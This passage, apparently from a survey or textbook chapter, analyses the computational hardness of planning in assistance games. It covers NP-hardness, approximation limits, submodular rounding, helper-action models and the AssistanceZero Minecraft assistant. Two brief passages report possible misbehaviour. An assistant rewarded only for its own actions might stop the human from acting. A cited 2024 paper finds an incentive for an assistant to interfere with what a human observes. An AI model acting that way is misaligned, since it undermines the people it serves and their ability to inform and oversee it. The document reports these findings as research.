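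In the two-step kitchen, suppose the assistant plans to prepare meat first, then a tomato if the human opened with a tomato, and otherwise nothing. If the human wants soup, opening with a tomato leads to a reward of 1, while opening with bread leads to 0 because the assistant would not then supply the fourth unit. If the human wants a sandwich, opening with bread leads to 1 and opening with a tomato leads to 0. The human's best first action therefore signals which meal they want, and the plan is worth 1. If the assistant instead planned to do nothing at the second step whatever the human did, the human could still complete a sandwich but not soup, so that plan would be worth 1/2.

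This method works out the human's best response to every candidate plan and then picks the plan with the highest value, so it avoids getting stuck at 1/2, as alternating improvement could in the same kitchen. The method also requires that the assistant have no private observations. Otherwise, the human would not know which branch of the plan the assistant was following, and could not simply pick the best action for each preference.

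Some of the calculated signals are not obvious. In one of Malik and colleagues' solutions, the assistant starts with meat, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first move. The human loses a turn that could have been used for bread, but the assistant can infer that the human doesn't want soup, because a human who did would have started with a tomato.

Malik and colleagues also adapted the update to people who do not always choose the best action, by replacing the maximum with an average over the actions such a person might take.

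### What the faster update achieved

Malik and colleagues timed both updates on two-ingredient versions of the kitchen. The table shows how many seconds each took, on average, to find the assistant's optimal policy.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.307 |

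With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast. With four or more, the standard method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

A rough count of plans helps to explain the jump. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, including doing nothing. The standard method therefore has $3^2 \times 3 = 27$ actions with two recipes, 81 with three and 243 with four. Each two-step plan contains a first action and one follow-up for each of the human's three possible moves, so there are $27^4$, or about 530,000, plans with two recipes. With three recipes there are about 43 million, 81 times as many, and the measured time rose 89-fold. With four there would be about 3.5 billion. Under the modified update, there are $3^4 = 81$ two-step plans however many recipes there are. Extra recipes only add entries to each plan's list of values, and the time rises slowly.

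Malik and colleagues prove that each step of value iteration takes less computation by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}_H|^{|\Theta|}$. The number of plans still grows extremely fast with the horizon, so this is consistent with the hardness result. If both players have four actions, the assistant has 4 one-step plans, $4 \times 4^4 = 1{,}024$ two-step plans and about 4.4 trillion three-step plans. The algorithm discards plans that are never the best, which often helps a great deal but isn't guaranteed to leave only a few.

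The number of ingredients matters more than the number of recipes, because each new ingredient gives each player another action and multiplies the number of possible tallies. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The table of preference sets is practical for long games if there are few preferences, since it grows exponentially with the number of preferences. The modified update can handle many preferences, but its list of plans can become very large as the game gets longer or the human gets more actions. Neither method is practical for the game built from a Boolean formula, which has many preferences and many steps, even though each player has only two actions.

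For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues added their update to two approximate methods. The first, point-based value iteration, plans only for a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour of computing time, the ordinary version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The modified version also reached the maximum with six and seven ingredients. The second method, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many plays of the game. With six or seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the game within 30,000 simulations. One of the games Malik and colleagues solved had about ten billion states.

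These games still had few possible preferences. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. In 2025 they trained an assistant to help build houses in a game based on Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. No algorithm could list that many goals, so a running time polynomial in $|\Theta|$ would not help. Their method uses a neural network and a search through simulated play to approximate a best response to a fixed model of the human, rather than compute an optimal policy pair.

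### Games that one signal can settle

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, judge that planning over beliefs is still too slow for an assistant to do while it works, even with the 2018 update. They looked instead for games that are easy to solve exactly, and found a class in which the human can reveal $\theta$ with a single action without lasting loss. In their version, the human moves first at each step and the assistant sees the move before replying. After the first move, $C$ contains one preference, and the rest of the game is an MDP in which one planner controls both players.

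Their example is a building task with two possible target shapes. At one point the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. Suppose the assistant expects a human who ignores it and picks at random among equally good moves. If it assigns probability $b$ to the first shape, seeing a block at the side raises this to $\frac{2b}{1+b}$. A probability of 0.2 rises only to 1/3, and the assistant goes on to build the second shape. If a human who wants the second shape always puts the block on top, a block at the side identifies the first shape with certainty. Always choosing the top is no worse for that human, because both moves are equally good for the second shape.

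Lazarski and Fisac prove that in this class a short sequence of best responses leads to an optimal pair. The first step is to find the assistant's best response to a human who ignores it. The second is to find the human's best response to that assistant, and the third is to find the assistant's best response to the human's new behavior.

The human has to be able to match each preference with a different action without losing too much reward. When there are more preferences than actions, some preferences have to share an action. Choosing which ones is NP-hard even in a game with a single exchange, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that approximating the best choice can also be intractable.

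## Why is even a single exchange hard to optimise?

The smallest assistance game that still involves communication has a single exchange. The human sees $\theta$ and acts, the assistant sees the action and replies, both receive the reward $r(a_H, a_A; \theta)$, and the game ends. This is a standard assistance game with two steps, and it satisfies all six assumptions. The public state records the human's first action, and the assistant's first action and the human's second action have no effect.

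A pair of policies for this game is two short lists, one with an action for each preference and the other with a reply for each human action. An algorithm can check a proposed pair in polynomial time, so the planning problem is in NP, whereas planning for longer games is PSPACE-complete. The single-exchange problem is still NP-hard. The Boolean-formula game in the previous section showed only that the exact optimum is hard to find, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to find a pair that always earns more than about 63 per cent of the best possible reward.

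### Choosing menus with two buttons

The proof starts from a problem called maximum coverage. Given a collection of sets and a number $k$, the task is to choose $k$ of the sets so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Take the elements 1 to 6, with $k = 2$ and three sets:

$$A = \{1,2,3,4\}, \quad B = \{1,3,5\}, \quad C = \{2,4,6\}.$$

To turn this into an assistance game, let each element be a preference, with all six equally likely, and let each set be an action of the assistant, such as ordering a particular lunch menu. Menu $A$ suits a human with preference 1, 2, 3 or 4. The pair earns 1 if the assistant orders a menu that suits the human and 0 otherwise. The human has $k$ actions, here pressing a left or a right button, which can send a signal but do not affect the reward.

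The assistant's policy maps each button to a menu, so it selects at most two menus. A human who knows the policy can get a suitable lunch exactly when one of those menus suits them. The expected reward is therefore the fraction of the six elements that the selected sets cover. Conversely, any two sets give a policy pair whose expected reward is the fraction they cover, because the assistant can assign one set to each button and the human can press a button whose menu is suitable. Finding the best policy pair therefore means solving the coverage problem.

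Allowing random policies doesn't make the problem easier. For any human policy, an algorithm can compute the probability of each preference given each signal, then have the assistant respond to each signal with the reply that has the highest average reward. This never lowers the average reward, and it turns any good pair of random policies into a good choice of sets.

A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the set that covers the most new elements. In the example, it starts with $A$, which covers four elements, and then adds $B$ or $C$, either of which covers only one more. It therefore serves five of the six preferences, while $B$ and $C$ together serve all six.

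Improving one player's policy at a time may not repair the greedy plan. Suppose the assistant orders $A$ after the left button and $B$ after the right, and the human presses right only for preference 5. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone. But the human would do equally well by pressing right for preferences 1, 3 and 5. The left button would then stand for 2, 4 and 6, and the assistant would do better to answer it with $C$, which leads to the perfect pair. Each player's best response takes only a few comparisons to compute, but those comparisons give the human no reason to choose one of the two equally good policies over the other.

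### Why the limit is 63 per cent

The greedy algorithm has a guarantee, for which Feige, in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, gives a short proof. Let the best $k$ sets cover $n^*$ elements, and suppose the greedy choices have covered $c$ elements so far. The best sets contain at least $n^* - c$ elements that are still uncovered, so at least one of those sets would add $(n^* - c)/k$ or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as many. Each choice therefore removes at least a fraction $1/k$ of the shortfall. After $k$ choices, the greedy algorithm has covered at least

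$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of what the best sets cover. That is 3/4 with two signals, about 0.704 with three and 0.651 with ten, and it falls towards $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ as $k$ grows.

Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant for every $k$. More precisely, for any $\delta > 0$ it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything from collections in which no $k$ sets cover more than $1 - 1/e + \delta$ of the elements. In the game, a planner who knows that a perfect pair exists may therefore still be unable to find a pair that satisfies 64 per cent of preferences.

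The same expression appears in both results because Feige builds the hard collections from blocks in which badly chosen sets overlap as random sets would. The points of a block are strings of digits from 0 to $b - 1$. Each position in the string splits the block into $b$ equal sets, according to the digit in that position. The $b$ sets from one position cover the block without overlapping. If $b$ sets come from $b$ different positions, each covers only $1/b$ of what the others leave uncovered, so together they cover a fraction $1 - (1 - 1/b)^b$ of the block.

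With two digits and two positions, the points are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The sets "first digit 0" and "first digit 1" cover all four points, but "first digit 0" and "second digit 0" cover only three. In the full construction, each set covers parts of many blocks, and a logical formula determines how the parts fit together. If some assignment makes the formula true, we can use it to choose sets that match in every block. If every assignment leaves a fixed fraction of the clauses false, the chosen sets match in almost none of the blocks.

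Feige (2002), in *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, calls a ratio an approximation threshold if a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve it but doing better is NP-hard. The signalling game has an approximation threshold of $1 - 1/e$.

A ratio like this is meaningful only when rewards have a natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the best pair unchanged, but if that pair used to earn 1, a pair that used to earn nothing now earns half of the optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1, as in the lunch game, the result means that in the worst case an efficient planner may leave more than a third of the preferences unserved when it was possible to serve them all.

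### When the human's action also does some of the work

In most assistance games, the human's actions are useful in themselves. In the kitchen example, every move that signals a recipe also puts food on the counter. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can still achieve a $1 - 1/e$ approximation for any single exchange with non-negative rewards.

As in Malik and colleagues' faster update, the planner only has to search over assistant policies. We can write an assistant policy as a set of pairs $(a_H, a_A)$, each meaning that the assistant answers the human action $a_H$ with $a_A$. A set with two different answers to the same human action is not a valid policy. A set that leaves some human actions unanswered is a partial policy, which the planner can complete later.

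The valid sets form a matroid. A matroid consists of a finite set of elements and a family of its subsets, called independent sets, with two properties (the family must also contain the empty set):

1. Every subset of an independent set is independent.
2. If one independent set is larger than another, it contains some element that can join the smaller one without destroying its independence.

The second property holds because a larger partial policy must include a response to some human action for which the smaller one has none. This matroid is a simple kind called a partition matroid, in which the elements are divided into separate groups and an independent set can contain only a limited number from each. Each group contains all the pairs with the same human action, and the limit is one pair per group.

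The planner's objective is the value of assistance, which is the most that a human with preference $\theta$ can earn from a set of pairs $S$:

$$V_\theta(S) = \max \{\, r(a_H, a_A; \theta) : (a_H, a_A) \in S \,\}, \qquad V_\theta(\varnothing) = 0.$$

This function is submodular, meaning that an addition is worth less the more one already has. Formally, $f$ is submodular if, whenever $S'$ is a subset of $S$ and $x$ is not in $S$,

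$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \le f(S' \cup \{x\}) - f(S').$$

Adding a pair $x$ to $S$ raises $V_\theta$ only if $x$ has a higher reward under $\theta$ than the best pair already in $S$, and the gain is the difference between the two rewards. Enlarging $S$ never makes its best pair worse, so it never increases the gain from adding $x$. $V_\theta$ is therefore submodular, and so is its average over the prior, which is the expected reward the planner wants to maximise.

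The greedy algorithm guarantees only half of the optimum under a matroid constraint. Suppose a human wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and brings either a mug or a teapot. The assistant then adds tea or coffee. Tea works in both vessels, but coffee works only in the mug. The greedy algorithm may start by assigning tea to the mug, because no other first choice is better. Coffee can then no longer be served, so the expected reward is 1/2. In the best plan, the mug means coffee and the teapot means tea, and the human always gets the right drink. This could not happen in the lunch game, because its buttons are interchangeable and it does not matter which one the algorithm uses up first.

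Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák (2007), in *Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint*, raised the guarantee from 1/2 to $1 - 1/e$ for a class of functions that includes the expected value of assistance. Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, reached the same ratio more simply. Their method improves the greedy algorithm's answer with a local search that scores candidates by an auxiliary function instead of the true objective. The better ratio requires more computation. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), methods that use continuous versions of the objective typically evaluate it far more often than the greedy algorithm does.

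### Rounding a random policy

For a single exchange we can prove the guarantee directly, using a formula from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' paper. For a given preference, rank all the pairs from best to worst, with rewards $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots$ and a final 0 at the end of the list. Then

$$V_\theta(S) = \sum_j (\alpha_j - \alpha_{j+1}) \cdot [\,S \text{ contains one of the } j \text{ best pairs}\,],$$

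where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

We now let the planner give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights of the possible answers to each human action adding up to 1. We also replace the bracket with $\min\{1, z_j\}$, where $z_j$ is the total weight of the $j$ best pairs. Maximising the resulting expression is a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Its maximum is at least the true optimum, because an ordinary policy, whose weights are all 0 or 1, has the same value under both formulas.

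The planner then treats the weights as probabilities and independently draws one answer for each of the $M_H$ human actions. The probability that at least one of the $j$ best pairs comes up is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{z_j}{M_H}\right)^{M_H} \ge \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{M_H}\right)^{M_H}\right] \min\{1, z_j\}.$$

Every term in the sum therefore keeps at least the fraction in square brackets, which is always above $1 - 1/e$. The planner pairs the policy it drew with the human's best response to it.

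In the lunch game, one solution of the linear programme gives menus $B$ and $C$ a weight of 1/2 each after either button. Each preference then has a total weight of 1 on menus that suit it, so the linear programme's value is 1, the maximum. But independent draws assign the same menu to both buttons half the time, so the expected reward is only 3/4, which is exactly the guarantee for two human actions. The planner can avoid this randomness by fixing the buttons one at a time, each time choosing the answer of positive weight with the highest expected reward. If it assigns $B$ to the left button, $C$ is then best for the right one, and this pair achieves the full reward of 1.

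Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate form of this rounding because their players must learn over many rounds.

### When a single exchange is easy

The lunch game would be trivial with a third button, because the human could name the menu. More generally, if signals are free and there are at least as many of them as assistant actions, the human can tell the assistant what to do. If there are at least as many free signals as preferences, the human can reveal $\theta$ exactly, and the planner only has to look up the best reply to each preference.

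This works only if the human can send signals without losing reward. If we added a thousand buttons to the lunch game that always lead to a reward of 0, there would be far more human actions than preferences, but the problem would be no easier.

When the human has few actions, a planner can try every assistant policy. There are $M_A^{M_H}$ policies, where $M_A$ is the number of assistant actions and $M_H$ the number of human actions, and scoring each one takes about $N \cdot M_H$ steps for $N$ preferences. If the assistant has 100 actions and the human has two, there are 10,000 policies. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of human actions, but the exponent grows with that number. With ten human actions, the same assistant has $10^{20}$ policies.

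Complexity theorists used to have evidence that the exponent has to grow in this way. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (2019) proved that no algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $k$ can beat $1 - 1/e$, assuming a conjecture called Gap-ETH. Gap-ETH is a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis, so the disproof of that hypothesis in 2026 disproved Gap-ETH too. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024) derived a similar bound for coverage from the exponential time hypothesis itself, so that bound is no longer supported either. Losing these bounds does not by itself give a faster algorithm. Feige's threshold is unaffected because it assumes only that P differs from NP.

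With few preferences, the planner can list the human's policies instead. There are $M_H^N$ of them, and finding the assistant's best response to each takes one pass through the table. For each human action, the planner adds up each reply's rewards over the preferences that lead to that action, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the reply with the highest total. Two preferences and 100 human actions again give 10,000 policies.

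Limiting the assistant to a few actions helps if signals are free, but not in general. Suppose each preference is a clause of a 3-SAT formula. The human names a variable, the assistant replies "true" or "false", and they earn 1 if that value makes the clause true. The assistant's policy is then an assignment of values to all the variables, so the best pair of policies earns 1 for every preference exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. The game is therefore NP-hard even with only two assistant actions and at most three useful human actions for each preference, though the human may have thousands of actions in total.

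The difficulty therefore arises when the human has to express many preferences through few useful actions, so that different preferences must share a reply. Even then, the problem is hard only if the preferences can share replies in many conflicting ways. Suppose every assistant action suits exactly one preference and sending a signal doesn't reduce the reward. A human with $k$ signals should then use them for the $k$ most likely preferences. The pair loses reward whenever any other preference comes up, but the planner can find the best policies by sorting the preferences by probability.

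## What is gained by treating the human's behaviour as fixed?

A planner who already knows how the human will behave has only the assistant's policy left to choose. Suppose the human follows a known function $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each preference. The planner then needs no prescriptions, because this function already specifies what the human does under every preference. The human becomes part of the environment, and the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is $(s, \theta)$. If the assistant takes action $a_A$, the probability that the human takes $a_H$ and the world moves to $s'$ is

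$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A),$$

while $\theta$ stays the same. The assistant sees both $a_H$ and $s'$. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP and credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with proving the equivalence in 2020. In the earlier example with ten preferences, this leaves four actions to choose from at each step instead of over four million.

However, the belief becomes more complicated if the human acts partly at random. Their actions may then change the probabilities of different preferences without ruling any out, so a table of the remaining sets of preferences is no longer enough.

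### Why the worst case stays hard

In a single exchange, fixing the human removes all the difficulty, because finding the best replies takes only one pass through the reward table.

Over many steps, computing a best response is PSPACE-complete, like computing an optimal pair. It is in PSPACE because the input now lists every action, so Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's theorem about POMDPs applies directly. It is PSPACE-hard because, if the human's policy in the Boolean-formula game used earlier for the standard assistance game is fixed as "claim as soon as a literal in your clause becomes true", the assistant's best response is still worth 1 if and only if the formula is true.

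Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, prove a similar result for hidden-goal MDPs. In this model, a person with a hidden goal takes turns with an assistant, who sees the world state and the person's actions. The person's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and need not be a good one. Planning for the assistant is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a deterministic effect, whereas planning in POMDPs with deterministic effects is only NP-complete. The difference arises because the person can still act at random. In the proof, the person's random choices set the "for every" variables of the formula, so the environment needs no randomness.

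Some fixed human policies make the problem easy. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers a human who either does nothing or communicates the whole reward function in one turn. If the timing of that turn does not depend on $\theta$, the assistant learns nothing about $\theta$ until the message arrives, and then learns it completely. From a given starting state, the assistant's belief can therefore take at most $|\Theta| + 1$ values, so a planner can work backwards as in an MDP. Until the message arrives, the best assistant weighs the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whichever reward function is correct.

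### Help that can do no harm

Fern and colleagues also define a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. For every action the person might take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door the person would walk through or offering a shortcut to a folder. The person accepts the help whenever it suits their goal, and the pair earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise the person carries on as usual, and the wrong suggestion carries no penalty.

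Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete in this model if the environment is random, but a simple rule comes close to the optimum. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. It then offers the help that would suit the largest share of those goals, weighted by their prior probabilities.

Each rejected suggestion at least halves the total probability of the goals on the list. If the suggestion suited at least half of that probability, the rejection removes all of those goals. If it suited less than half, then so did the action that the person took instead, because the assistant had chosen the most widely suitable one, and only goals that suit the person's action remain. After $n$ rejections, the remaining goals have a total probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so

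$$n \le \log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)}.$$

Fern and colleagues measure regret against an assistant that knows the goal and so earns a bonus at every step. Averaging the inequality over goals shows that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior, which is at most $\log_2$ of the number of goals. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the person rejects at most nine suggestions. Over 200 steps, the rule therefore earns at least 191 of the 200 possible bonuses, and the hardness result concerns only the few it may miss.

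No assistant can do much better in every case. If the person follows a binary tree to one of 1,024 equally likely goals, any assistant is equally likely to be right or wrong at each of the ten forks, so it makes five mistakes on average.

The rule also works with a wrong prior. An assistant that treats all goals as equally likely, whatever their true probabilities, still makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, where $N$ is the number of goals. The assistant can thus do without a common prior, the fifth assumption of the standard game, with a modest loss in performance.

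The complexity falls further if the person has few acceptable actions. If only one action is acceptable for each state and goal, the simple rule earns the highest possible expected reward. If the environment is also deterministic, a polynomial-time algorithm can minimise the worst-case number of mistakes. Fern and colleagues show that this minimisation problem is NP-complete when the number of acceptable actions is a constant greater than one.

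For more general problems, they estimate the goal from the person's actions and choose help with similar short-sighted rules. They argue that people often reveal their goals early, even if the assistant does nothing, so planning to gather information adds little. In their experiments, searching further ahead improved the results slightly but took significantly more computation.

### People who remember, learn or differ

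Real people's actions depend on internal states such as memory and mood, as well as on the current state and a fixed preference. The planner can add these internal states to the hidden state. The problem remains a POMDP as long as the planner has an accurate model of how they change and how they affect the person's actions.

An assistant might be helping someone who is still finding out which of two restaurants they prefer. It sees where they eat but not whether they enjoy the meal. After 20 visits to each restaurant, a person who only counts the good meals at each could be in any of $21 \times 21 = 441$ internal states. If they also remember which visits were good, there are $2^{40}$ possibilities, or about a trillion. The number also depends on how much the person's choices reveal. If they always return after a good meal and always switch after a bad one, each choice shows how the previous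 meal went, so the assistant soon knows what they remember.

A huge number of internal states does not by itself take the problem out of PSPACE if the horizon is polynomial and each step of the person's behaviour is easy to calculate. The planner can follow one public history at a time and sum over the private histories that fit it, reusing the same memory for each. It never has to choose what the person does in each internal state, which was the source of the doubly exponential growth with two planners. Large numbers of internal states are still difficult for practical algorithms, which have to represent a belief over them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) studies people with biased memories and beliefs, whom an assistant can help by reminding them of something they saw earlier. The assistant's belief has to cover a cognitive state that can keep growing, and the assistant must also pick a useful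 reminder from many past experiences.

People also differ in their biases, so *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats these as a second hidden parameter alongside the reward. With ten possible preferences and five kinds of bias, the assistant must consider 50 combinations.

### People who respond to the assistant's plan

Malik and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the human's behaviour is neither fixed nor free for the planner to choose. The human considers what the assistant will do next and works out the expected reward $Q(a_H)$ of each action, but doesn't always pick the best one. A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which

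$$\pi_H(a_H) \propto e^{\beta Q(a_H)}.$$

With a larger $\beta$, the human chooses the best action more reliably. The planner is given the rule that turns values into actions, so it still doesn't have to choose prescriptions and can use the averaged form of the faster update.

In the two-step kitchen, one policy for the assistant is to prepare meat first, then add a tomato only if the human started with one. Under this policy, the human has one right action out of four at each step, for either recipe. The pair succeeds about 96 per cent of the time with $\beta = 5$, but only about 17 per cent with $\beta = 1$.

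The averaged update evaluates each complete plan correctly, but it doesn't always lead to the best plan. Suppose the human earns 1 for the right action, and after a wrong one the assistant can choose a reply that earns 0.3 or one that earns 0. With $\beta = 5$, the expected reward is 0.979 if the assistant plans to earn 0.3 and 0.993 if it plans to earn 0, because the human makes the mistake more often when it loses less reward. Value iteration discards the reply that earns 0, so it misses the better plan. Malik and colleagues' proof of optimality covers perfectly rational humans, for whom a better reply never lowers the expected reward.

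*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that when the players may see only part of the world, the assistant can also have an incentive to interfere with what a Boltzmann-rational human observes.

### Building houses with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well an assistant can do in practice with a fixed model of the human. In their Minecraft game, two players build a house on a grid of $11 \times 10 \times 10$ locations, and only the human sees the plan. A player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. A correct change to the building earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. The houses come from an existing collection of human-built houses, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

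They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier steps. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. The reward was noisy because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward was that placing or breaking blocks tended to lower it.

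Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game. Such an assistant might prevent the human from acting so that it could take the actions itself.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move, but in an assistance game both depend on a preference that the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts the human's next action and the type of block that belongs at each location, in addition to AlphaZero's two outputs, a suggested policy and an estimate of future reward.

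The search uses these predictions to simulate the game:

1. It picks a promising assistant action and samples a human action from the network's prediction.
2. It works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
3. It repeats this until it reaches a new situation, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
4. It uses the result to update its estimates for the actions that led there.

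The network represents uncertainty about the house with ten probabilities at each of 1,100 locations, so the algorithm doesn't list the possible houses. The reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs at that location, so if the network gives a probability $p$ that the block is right, the expected immediate reward is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. The probabilities don't record how different parts of the house go together, but the network can take such patterns into account when it makes new predictions after every action.

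Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with a simulated human that imitated real players, on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Recurrent PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

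AssistanceZero did just as well without search at test time, so its advantage comes from what the network learned in training. Without a recurrent network, AssistanceZero contributed nothing.

With a more realistic simulated human, the assistant reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating an expert human helper, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on example answers, reduced them only to 241.

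Sixteen people then each built the same house five times in a study. The first time was for practice. The other four times, in varying order, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. For helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break similar ones.

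This is consistent with the hardness results. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with other assistants and with people, so the experiments do not measure how far it falls short of a true best response. The game is also much easier than the worst case. Houses have regular shapes, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks, and some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan. Mistakes do little harm because removing a wrong block earns back the lost point, whereas the assistant in the Boolean-formula game can never undo a choice. The number of possible goals is therefore a poor guide to how hard a game is.

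### What a planner loses by not choosing the human's policy

A fixed human policy can include whatever teaching people already do, but the planner can't have the human signal in a new way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a game about making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, where the preference $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

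A human who ignores the robot makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response is to make 90 of whichever item the human made two of, or 50 of each if the human made one of each.

Suppose that $\theta = 0.49$. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth 1, and the robot's 100 items are worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. For any $\theta$, making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to $92(1 - \theta)$. One of each is therefore better than two staples when $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.446, and by symmetry better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below $51/92$, or about 0.554.

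The robot's policy is still a best response to this new human, and the two policies together are optimal. The expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.27.

Teaching matters more in the cooking task studied by Malik and colleagues. They compared optimal human-assistant pairs with pairs in which the human chooses as if alone and the assistant responds as well as it can. With three ingredients, the optimal pairs always made the right recipe, while the others failed up to half the time, even though the assistant's model of the human was exactly right.

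### When the model of the human is wrong

If the assistant's model of the human is correct, its best response never does worse than leaving the human alone, provided it is allowed to do nothing. A wrong model removes this guarantee. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example in which good advice makes things worse. A user first chooses between left, which earns 0.5 and ends the task, and right, which leads to a second choice where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at first and would choose at random later, so they earn 0.5 without help.

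An assistant that assumes perfect obedience suggests going right both times. If the user follows each suggestion with probability $\alpha$, the expected reward is

$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{2} + \alpha^2,$$

which is below 0.5 whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1/2. At $\alpha = 1/4$ it is about 0.44. An assistant that knew $\alpha$ would suggest going left in these cases. In simulations on a grid, Dieckow and Murena found that assistance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would follow its advice. An assistant that estimated $\alpha$ and the user's habits during the task did as well as one that knew them, for values of $\alpha$ up to 0.3.

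Convenient mathematical models of people can also be inaccurate. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans for training their Minecraft assistant. Two used reinforcement learning to build houses alone, and one of these two approximated Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted real people's actions poorly and finished the house within ten minutes, while real people completed 80 per cent of it in that time. They also produced the worst assistants. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, completing at most 41 per cent in ten minutes. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning. The imitation data came from just 18 recorded games by five people.

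Training with only a few kinds of partner can leave an assistant unprepared for others. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to help with tasks such as feeding and bathing. They trained each robot with five simulated people and tested it with 625 others who had different preferences about force, speed and contact. The robots did significantly worse with the new partners, almost entirely because they adapted poorly to the new preferences. The researchers had deliberately chosen five similar training partners, and the gap shrank considerably when they used more partners or chose them at random. The robots could observe their partners' preferences, so an assistant that also had to infer them would face a harder task.

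How the human behaves can matter more than which model of the human the assistant uses. Malik and colleagues trained assistants on different human models and paired them with several kinds of simulated human in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. When the human chose actions with the assistant's learning in mind, the pairs made the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the human sometimes made mistakes. When the human acted as if alone, the pairs succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the human was otherwise rational, and about 40 per cent if not. A very preliminary pilot study suggested that real people teach the robot when they work with one.

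Assuming the human makes some mistakes can even make teaching easier. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation experiment, a simulated human demonstrated a route to a robot, which inferred the reward from it. The robot did best when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. It learned nothing from the route if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different preferences fit the same route, so the human could not show which was right.

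## Which changes in who sees what bring the hardness back?

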